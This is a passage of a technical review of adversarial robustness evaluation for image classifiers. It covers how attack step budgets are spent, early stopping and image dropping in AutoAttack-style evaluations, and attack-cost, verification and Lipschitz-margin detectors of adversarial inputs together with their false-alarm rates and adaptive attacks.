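With a limit of 100 steps per input, the easy inputs use 600 steps in total, the slow ones 1,600 and the hopeless ones 2,000. Early stopping already removes all the unnecessary steps on the 80 attackable inputs, so perfect routing removes only the 2,000 steps spent on the hopeless ones.

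The same holds for any mixture of inputs. Under a uniform limit with early stopping, the attack succeeds on the inputs that need the fewest steps. No other policy can find the same number of adversarial examples using fewer steps on the inputs where it succeeds, so it can only save steps on the inputs where the attack fails. Giving easy inputs a lower limit saves nothing if the attack would have succeeded on them before reaching that limit.

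This makes the routing results harder to interpret. In the table, routing with limits of 10 and 85 allows an average of 40 steps per input, the same as the uniform limit of 40. It finds 20 more adversarial examples but runs 3,900 steps instead of 2,200, and a uniform limit of 80 finds just as many with 3,800. Xu and colleagues matched the uniform control to the routing's average limit. They define average cost as the steps allocated to each image, but they plot success against the steps executed. If the fixed-limit curve is also based on executed steps, it is the fairest of the three comparisons, and the gains in that comparison were 0.6 to 3.1 points.

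Their rule also gives the most steps to the images with the highest scores, which are likely to include those that the attack cannot succeed on with any number of steps. This does little harm on BDD100K, where PGD eventually succeeded on nearly every photograph. On a network that resists many attacks, a tester should instead stop early on images beyond some level of difficulty.

### Two peaks of difficulty on robust networks

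Adversarially trained networks appear to have many inputs that attacks can't break within their iteration limit. *Opportunistic Target Selection* tested black-box attacks on two such ImageNet networks with 50 images. It describes the difficulty on one of them, a ResNet-50, as two-peaked, because attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed to succeed before the limit. On an ordinary ResNet-50, many images took 100 to 5,000 iterations to break.

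The counts are less clear-cut than the description. On the robust ResNet-50, 21 or 22 images survived, 9 or 10 were in the middle range, and only 18 to 20 were broken quickly. About a third of the successful attacks therefore took more than 100 iterations. A tester who stopped at 100 would have reported that more than 60% of the images survived, instead of 42% to 44%.

Even so, most of the iterations went to images on which the attack failed. If the limit was 10,000 iterations per image, as in the paper's main experiments, the 22 failures used 220,000. Together, the ten images in the middle range used at most 50,000, and the quick ones fewer than 2,000, so the failures took at least 80% of the total. On these images, a limit of 5,000 would have halved the iterations used on failures without losing an adversarial example, but 50 images are too few to set a limit for other networks.

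The surviving images were nearly the same whether the attack aimed for no particular class, a class chosen early, or the class that an earlier run had reached, but all three were versions of one attack. On the same two networks, an attack called SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images, while Square Attack succeeded on 56% to 70%. SimBA therefore failed on at least a quarter of the images where Square Attack succeeded, measured as a share of all images. An input that survives one attack up to its step limit may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

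White-box evaluations show the same concentration of work on a larger scale. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recorded how many queries AutoAttack used on 30 adversarially trained networks, counting both forward and backward passes. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and stops working on an input once one of the attacks succeeds. On networks where it succeeded on every input, it used about 190 queries per input. On the most robust network, which had a robust accuracy of 77.1%, it used 7,566 per input.

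The results for the other networks are consistent with roughly 200 queries for each input on which the attack succeeds and 9,750 for each input on which it fails. At those rates, about 99% of the queries on the most robust network went to inputs on which the attack failed, so better forecasts for the vulnerable inputs could save almost no queries there. AutoAttack still has to use some queries on the inputs that withstand it, because withstanding a long attack is the evidence that they are robust.

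### Dropping hard images during the evaluation

A tester can start the attack without knowing which inputs are hopeless. In the example with 100 inputs, running 10 steps on each takes 1,000 steps and finds the 60 easy ones. The tester can then rank the remaining 40 by their current loss and run another 70 steps on each of the top 20. If the ranking is perfect, this finds all 80 adversarial examples in 2,400 steps, only 200 more than perfect routing. If five of the top 20 are hopeless, the same number of steps finds 75.

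Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built an evaluation on this idea in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Their loss was the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. They attacked five networks for up to 2,000 iterations per image and noted which attacks succeeded. They then repeated the attack and recorded how the attackable images ranked by loss as it ran. After 100 iterations, these images still ranked anywhere in the top 60%, so a tester could safely have dropped only the bottom 40%. Much later, the attackable images that remained were in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%.

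Their schedule follows this pattern. The attack restarts repeatedly from new points, and at each restart the program ranks the images by loss and stops attacking those at the bottom:

1. The first round drops nothing and runs 25 attack steps per image.
2. Each later round drops another tenth of the images, until 90% are gone. The number of steps rises by five per round, up to 50.
3. After that, the dropped share rises more slowly, to 97%.

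If no attack succeeded, the 12 rounds needed to reach 97% would take about 215 attack steps per image on average, compared with 525 if the program kept every image.

On nearly 50 networks, Adaptive Auto Attack used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It also found slightly more adversarial examples, lowering the measured robust accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Even on the MMA network, where clean logit margins had ranked images badly, it measured a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack (41.27% versus 41.51%). The loss after some attack steps includes information about the region around the input that the clean margin lacks.

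Dropping images accounts for only part of these gains, because the method also uses successful attacks to learn which starting directions work on a given network. Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately by adding them to four existing attacks, with 500 iterations per image. With the learned starting directions already in use, dropping images lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.40 points on three of the networks and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on a fourth, Feature Scatter.

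Feature Scatter is one of three networks on which plain PGD overstated robust accuracy by 18 to 30 points compared with AutoAttack. On those three, the complete method cut forward passes by a factor of only about 2.7 and backward passes by about 1.5, so the saving was smallest on the networks that were hardest to attack.

The program counts every dropped image as robust, which biases its estimate of robust accuracy upward, as skipping inputs with large logit margins does. The lower accuracies show that the extra attacks on promising images more than made up for this bias on average, though some of the dropped images may not have been robust.

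### Stopping when the loss has little room to rise

Ranking images by loss shows which attacks are furthest ahead, but not which have finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball if its gradient stayed the same. For L∞ changes,

c = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (xₜ − x₀) · ∇L

where x₀ is the seed, xₜ is the current image and ∇L is the gradient there. The first term is the largest rise that any permitted change from the seed could produce. The second is the rise that the current change already accounts for. Take an image with two pixel values, a gradient of (3, −1) and ε = 0.1. At the seed, c is 0.4. After a change of (0.1, 0) it is 0.1, and at (0.1, −0.1), the best corner of the ball, it is zero. It is also zero wherever the gradient itself is zero.

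For 20 random CIFAR-10 examples, c fell steadily towards zero as PGD ran, while the losses levelled off at very different values. A single loss threshold would therefore stop some attacks too soon and others too late. In adversarial training, the researchers instead stopped PGD on each image once c fell below a threshold. They lowered this threshold from epoch to epoch so that the network trained on weak adversarial examples early and strong ones later.

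In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adopted the measure, called it first-order loss, and used it to choose adversarial examples for retraining. RobOT's search runs a fixed three iterations on each input, so it does not use the measure to decide when to stop. But first-order loss could help with the inputs that early stopping leaves running. If it is near zero and the prediction is still correct, more steps in the same run are unlikely to help, and the tester can restart from another point or give up. Neither study measured how many steps this would save in an evaluation.

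A low value can also be misleading. When gradient masking makes the gradient zero, the measure is zero from the start, and the tester would abandon an input for which another attack might immediately find an adversarial example. In the RobOT experiments, values were smaller on more robust networks, whose gradients are smaller. A single threshold for all networks would therefore stop attacks sooner on the more robust ones and could exaggerate how much more robust they are.

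RobOT's formula for L2 changes, ε · ‖∇L‖₂, would not work as a stopping signal. It omits the second term, so it doesn't account for how far the image has already moved. Suppose ε is 0.5, the gradient has length 2, and the image has reached the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient. The loss can't rise any further, so the full expression gives zero. RobOT's formula still gives 1, so an attack using it would keep running long after it had converged.

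### How evaluations in 2026 cut their cost

Many testers shorten the attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, ran 40 steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100, left out the FAB attack and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The remaining gradient attacks therefore took about a tenth of the usual total number of steps. The justification is that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and further steps on robust ones rarely help, which matches the two-peaked pattern. Some borderline images escaped, and the measured robust accuracies were about 0.5 points above those on the public RobustBench leaderboard.

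Wang argues that comparisons remain fair because the same shortened attack was used on every network, but that holds only if the networks have similar shares of borderline images. Sampling adds further error. A robust accuracy of 70% measured on 2,500 images has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Using the same images for both networks reduces the error in their difference, but the smallest improvement in the paper, 0.4 points, is still hard to tell from chance.

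The number of steps needed also depends on the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), PGD's loss levelled off before the limit of 20 steps, with a step size of ε/4. In *SDM* (2026), the results of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, stabilized only after a total of 500 iterations across several restarts. These findings are compatible because one run can converge quickly while restarts from other points continue to find adversarial examples that it missed. It is therefore reasonable to end a run once its loss levels off, but the flat loss is weak evidence that the input is robust.

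A tester can also reduce the computation each step needs. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* reports that the values inside a network soon change very little from one attack step to the next. Its method, Spiking-PGD, avoids some of the repeated calculation, and it matched or exceeded the success rates of other attacks with much less computation. The method does not need a forecast of difficulty, so a tester could combine it with early stopping or with dropping hard images.

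Scionis and colleagues divide the budget among attacks instead of inputs. They built sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input in total, adding queries wherever they improved the results most on 17 networks. Some attacks got only 100 or 200 queries, because running them longer rarely found a smaller change. The attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, so they continue after the first success and use as many queries on an easy input as on a hard one. Judging by how AutoAttack's query count varies across networks, even the 4,000-query set uses more queries than AutoAttack on networks with a robust accuracy below about 40%.

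The extra queries produce a full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which testers can use to reject weak defences early. More queries can only lower a network's curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network and skip the remaining two-thirds of its queries. This shows only that the new network would have the lower curve after 12,000 queries of the same attack, since a stronger attack could also lower the established network's curve.

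## Attack cost as a test for adversarial inputs

A tester starts from a clean seed and looks for an adversarial example nearby, but someone who runs a classifier as a public service receives inputs from strangers, some of which may already be adversarial examples. Attack cost can also help detect these, because an input whose prediction an attack can change in one or two steps may be the product of an earlier attack.

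### Why an adversarial example is easy to push back

Most attacks stop soon after they cross a decision boundary. An attack that moves straight toward the boundary in steps of 0.01 ends at most 0.01 past it. A second attack from there can change the prediction again in one step.

An attacker can increase an adversarial example's input margin, but never beyond ε, because the example lies within ε of its seed and the network assigns the seed to a different class. This limit holds whatever method the attacker uses.

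Clean inputs usually lie farther from a decision boundary than adversarial examples do. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to training, which keeps lowering the loss on ordinary examples and so tends to leave them far from a boundary. They computed CLEVER scores, which are estimated lower bounds on the input margin, for 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the clean images averaged 3.56, and adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.0004. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.385 and 0.0005.

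The difference was much smaller for the fast gradient sign method, whose single step can land well beyond the boundary. Its CIFAR-10 examples averaged 0.274.

CLEVER was far too slow to screen incoming images, taking about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. Zhao and colleagues therefore attack each input and measure the attack cost instead.

### How Attack as Defense scores an input

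They tried eight attacks and kept four. Two are the L∞ and L2 versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. The third, JSMA, alters a few pixels at a time. The fourth is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, which suits an operator who doesn't want to give the detector access to the network's gradients.

The fast gradient sign method was useless for this test because it takes the same amount of computation for every input. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave unstable measurements because it keeps searching for a smaller change after it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues raised the limit for the basic iterative method (BIM) from 10 iterations to 500 and stopped each run when the prediction first changed. Their score is the number of iterations used, which, unlike running time, doesn't depend on the machine.

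They turn this score into a decision in two ways. The first needs both clean and adversarial images. It records the attack costs of 1,000 of each, finds the 100 costs closest to that of a new input, and flags the input if most of those 100 belong to adversarial images. With several attacks, each input has a list of costs, and the method compares the lists.

The other needs only clean images. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their attack costs, after a transformation if the costs don't follow a bell curve, and then

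z = (cost − μ) / σ.

The detector flags an input if its z-score is below −1.28, which should also flag 10% of clean images. If clean images take 60 iterations on average with a standard deviation of 20, the detector flags any input that takes fewer than about 34. When four attacks are used, each with its own detector, an input passes if at least two detectors accept it.

### Detection rates and queries

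The table gives the AUROC, in percent, when BIM's iteration count is used to separate clean images from adversarial ones. The columns are the attacks that produced the adversarial examples. The first column includes each network's accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset and accuracy | Fast gradient sign | BIM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | – | 100.0 |
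| MNIST, 98.3% | 98.8 | – | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.3% | 71.2 | 86.4 | 95.5 | – | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 90.5% | 89.9 | – | 98.9 | 99.0 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, 77.4% | 97.6 | – | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.3 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the 71.2 to the network's poor accuracy, which leaves many clean images easy to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector worked well on the ImageNet network, which was even less accurate. The CLEVER scores suggest that overshooting is another cause, since examples from the fast gradient sign method were nearly as robust as clean images on the same CIFAR-10 network.

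A deployed detector needs a fixed threshold. The next table gives BIM's results with a fixed threshold and the average number of queries to the network per image.

| Dataset | Adversarial examples detected | Clean images accepted | Queries per adversarial example | Queries per clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | at least 89.7% | 16 | 148 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% | 14 | 65 |
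| ImageNet | 95.2% | 89.6% | 1 | 4 |

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks because the detector may have rejected up to a quarter of the clean images. Zhao and colleagues set the rejection threshold to match an earlier detector, which caught 90.6% of adversarial examples using 376 queries per clean image.

Clean images take the most queries, and they presumably make up most of the traffic. But the detector could stop counting queries and end the attack once the count exceeds the threshold, since further queries wouldn't change its decision. On CIFAR-10, where the threshold was 35, this would roughly halve the average of 65 queries. Each query also requires a gradient, so it takes longer than an ordinary prediction. The black-box attack needed no gradients but took 744 queries per clean image on CIFAR-10 and 451 on ImageNet.

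### Screening by verified radius

An attack can take many steps for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a masked gradient. A verifier avoids that problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, accept an input only if a verifier can prove that its prediction stays the same within a chosen L∞ distance. Once they fix the distance, each input takes one verifier call.

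Complete verification was too slow even on a toy network of 100 neurons, where each call took 11 seconds on average. An incomplete verifier took about a quarter of a second. It could prove nothing for some inputs, but for the rest it proved radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

The table gives the percentage of inputs that this screen rejected on a small convolutional MNIST network. Liu and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen images in each category. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that needs only the predicted class and produces adversarial examples very close to the decision boundary.

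| Required radius | Correctly classified | Misclassified, not attacked | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | 48 | 59 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 4 | 80 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 16 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These are excellent results for a small network on an easy dataset. On CIFAR-10, the screen failed against the fast gradient sign method. Correctly classified images and adversarial examples had the same average verified radius, 0.0017. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's 74% accuracy. The attack's single step of 0.1, or 25 colour levels, probably contributed as well.

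The verifier proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so an adversarial example far enough inside the wrong class would pass with a valid proof.

Liu and colleagues were aware of this and proposed a second check. On 25 of their 34 networks, the verified radii of valid inputs were consistent with a normal distribution, so they reasoned that an attacker would have to match that distribution as well as reach a large radius. But their rule accepts an input if its radius exceeds a threshold *or* if the recent radii still look normal. An adversarial example with a large radius therefore passes without matching the distribution, and the second check can only admit more inputs.

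### A margin test with a certificate

The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, comes with a guarantee for attacks up to a stated L2 limit. An attack has to use up the true class's lead and then build a lead for the wrong class, and a Lipschitz bound limits how much it can do of both. Let q be an input's logit margin and L a bound on how fast the network's whole output vector can change. If a seed x and an adversarial example x̂ are within ε of each other, then

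q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

The factor √2 appears because the gap between two logits can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the output vector. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the right side is 0.42, so if the seed's margin was 0.3, the adversarial example's margin is at most 0.12. The detector doesn't have access to the seed, but the seed's margin can't be negative, so flagging every input with a margin of at most √2Lε catches every successful attack within ε.

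This guarantee holds only if L is valid and the attacker stays within ε. The researchers tested the detector on SortNet, a network built so that L is at most 1. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Their discussion gives 35–41% at ε = 0.5, but those numbers match the uncertified versions of the detector in their results.

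The comparison with earlier methods is also doubtful. The same Lipschitz bound certifies a clean prediction within a radius of q/(√2L), so the new rule flags exactly the inputs whose certified radius is below ε. The researchers list flagging by certified radius as a separate baseline on the same network, with a false alarm rate of 59.0% at ε = 0.3. The new rule should have the same rate unless the baseline used a looser constant.

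For ordinary networks, known values of L are far too large to be useful, so the researchers estimate the slope at each input. They run up to ten BIM steps from the incoming input z, within a ball of radius ε, and call the result z′. Let q(z′) be the lead that z's predicted class still has at z′, which is negative if the prediction has changed. The estimate and the rule are

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε), and flag z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

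Substituting the first into the second gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which is true exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. So this detector flags an input whenever a ten-step attack can change its prediction within ε. It is very close to Attack as Defense, but it limits distance instead of setting a threshold on steps.

The false-alarm rate is therefore the attack's success rate on clean images. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples detected, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

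| L2 limit | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 / 29.5 | 94.9 / 7.0 | 97.4 / 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 100 / 74.8 | 97.0 / 18.0 | 97.5 / 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 92.7 | 98.4 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 14.0 |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 0.5, the detector catches every attack, but only because it rejects nearly every input. Adversarial training makes the detector usable because it leaves fewer clean images vulnerable. For L∞ changes, a second version of the detector flagged 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

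The researchers also ran the 2024 journal version of Attack as Defense on the ImageNet transformer. At a limit of 0.1, it detected 89.5% of adversarial examples with 11.2% false alarms, and the new detector was clearly better. At a limit of 0.5, the older method detected 90.3%, again with 11.2% false alarms, while the new detector caught 97.0% with 14.0% false alarms. The choice at 0.5 depends on whether missed adversarial examples or false alarms are worse. The new detector took 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image.

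When the slope is estimated, the certificate covers only some detections. It applies when the estimate, L′, is at least as steep as the slope between the adversarial example and its seed, which was true for 63% to 83% of the attacks tested on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. An operator can't check this condition on a live input because the seed is unknown, so no individual rejection comes with a proof.

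### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who knows that the defender measures fragility can aim for a point deeper inside the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and showed that such knowledge can greatly help an attacker. They concluded that detection was much harder than researchers had thought, and many of the detectors failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

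The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence parameter, κ, for this purpose. The attack normally stops improving an example once the wrong class leads, but raising κ makes it continue until the wrong class leads by κ. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 100 images per dataset. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the iterations needed to push the example back from 1 to 43, while the L2 size of the change grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, a κ of 6 raised the count from 1.4 to 24 and doubled the change from 0.41 to 0.82. If those counts are comparable with the CIFAR-10 threshold of 35, a κ of about 9 would be enough to pass.

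They accept that this attack is feasible but argue that larger changes are easier to detect by other means. On MNIST they added an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs ordinary images and flags inputs it reconstructs badly. The fragility test alone caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. The autoencoder missed 21% at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20, and the two together caught every example.

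On CIFAR-10, they combined the test with adversarial training and let the attack change each image by up to 1.6 in L2 distance. Without the test, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0 and 21% at κ = 10. With the test, the success rate was never above 3%.

These tests are encouraging but fairly weak. Raising κ makes an example more robust in general but doesn't target what the detector measures. Zhao and colleagues considered adding the defender's attack cost to the attacker's objective, but dismissed this as infeasible because attack cost has no gradient and each evaluation requires another attack. An attacker could still optimize a smooth substitute for it, or look for places where the defender's gradients are misleading. The autoencoder was a defence that Carlini and Wagner had reported breaking in 2017. Zhao and colleagues give no adaptive result for the detector alone on an ordinary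 CIFAR-10 network, where their measurements suggest that evasion takes only a modest extra change.

A related detector has already failed such a test. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and it also judged an input by how the model's prediction responds to small changes in that input. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry defeated it with an attack designed for it, as part of a re-evaluation of a set of published defences.

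The October 2026 detector gives an attacker fewer ways to evade it. Its distance limit equals the attacker's, and every adversarial example within ε of its seed has another class within ε. An attack can therefore evade detection only if the detector's ten-step search fails to find another class. The researchers tried an attack that maximizes the wrong class's lead. Counting attempts that didn't fool the network or were detected as failures, the attack succeeded 0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet. The published tests don't include a more direct attack that looks for points where the ten-step search fails.

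### Tramèr's link between detection and classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to distrust strong detection results. Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that works against attacks up to distance ε can build a classifier that resists attacks up to ε/2.

Given an input z, the classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around z for any point that the detector accepts, and returns the network's prediction at that point. Suppose z is an altered version of a clean image x, at most ε/2 away, and that the network classifies x correctly and the detector accepts x. The search must then succeed, because x itself is in the ball. It may find a different accepted point, but that point is within ε/2 of z and so within ε of x. The network must classify that point correctly too, because otherwise the point would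 be an adversarial example that the detector had missed, and by assumption there are none.

The distance is halved because the argument uses it twice, once from x to z and once from z to the accepted point.

Nobody could run this classifier on real images, since the search covers a ball with thousands of dimensions. A good detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier is equally robust. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so Tramèr uses it to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The researchers had more likely tested their detectors against weak attacks.

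The adaptive CIFAR-10 result for Attack as Defense is similarly suspect. If correct, it implies a classifier that resists nearly every attack within 0.8 on the images the detector accepts. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above was vulnerable on about 30% of clean images at 0.5.

A similar argument shows that a detector could use half the threshold. Suppose it flags only inputs with an input margin of at most ε/2. If an attacker changes the class of an accepted clean image by moving it up to ε, the midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of the clean one and so still has the original class. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the altered image, which has a different class, so the detector flags the altered image. The detector would lose its guarantee only for clean images it would have rejected anyway. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a threshold of 0.05 would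 protect accepted images against attacks of up to 0.1, with a false alarm rate of 15.3% instead of 29.5%.

### Fragile inputs that nobody attacked

Fragility doesn't show that someone attacked an input. In Liu and colleagues' table, requiring a radius of 0.01 rejected 80% of the images that the network had misclassified without any attack. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) found the same pattern on larger networks. On a ResNet-18, the median estimated input margin was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Adversarial training raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005, but the margin separated the two groups no better than before.

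Yan and Weng deliberately use this to find ordinary mistakes. They apply the linear formula for the margin along one gradient direction, which requires computing one gradient and a few predictions. Their method processed 825 images per second, compared with 18 for the FAB attack, and found mistakes almost as well.

Whether flagging a misclassified image counts as a false alarm depends on the system's purpose. A system meant to withhold wrong predictions should reject the image, but one that blocks users for sending attacks would block an innocent user because the network made a mistake.

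Rejecting correctly classified images does harm in both cases. Yan and Weng trained networks to widen the difference in margins, but to catch 95% of the mistakes, they still had to reject 14% to 17% of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. Ranking images by the network's highest probability instead lowered the ImageNet figure to 47%.

When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true detections. Suppose 100 of 100,000 incoming images are adversarial. At the ImageNet detection and false-alarm rates for Attack as Defense, the detector would catch about 95 of the adversarial images and flag about 10,390 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

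### Recovering the original class

Refusing a flagged input isn't always acceptable. For example, a car that rejects an altered stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack the flagged image again until its prediction changes, and take the new class as the image's class before it was altered. If the first attack barely crossed a decision boundary, the smallest change that moves the image out of the wrong class usually returns it to the original one.

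The experiments covered seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. When the first attack accepted any wrong class, attacking the adversarial example again recovered the original class at least 91% of the time. The second attack needed only small changes. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack had moved images by 0.157 on average, and BIM reversed the prediction with a change of only 0.0005.

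An adversarial example can be far from its original and still be easy to push back across the decision boundary. HopSkipJump's ImageNet examples were at an average distance of 23 from their originals, but recovery succeeded at least 99.7% of the time because HopSkipJump ends almost on the boundary. The second attack also doesn't need to retrace the first. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the second change was nearly perpendicular to the first.

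Recovering the original class is much less reliable when the attacker chooses which wrong class to target. Morimoto and colleagues aimed attacks at the class the network had ranked fifth. They recovered the original class for 85% to 89% of examples when the first attack was BIM, but for only 12% to 17% when it was the fast gradient sign method. A single large step can move an image far into the target class's region, where a third class may be closer than the original.

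The method also treats every image it receives as adversarial. It continues until the prediction changes, so a clean image that the network had classified correctly always ends up with a wrong label. In the example with 100,000 images, it could fix at most 95 wrong predictions and would make about 10,390 correct ones wrong.
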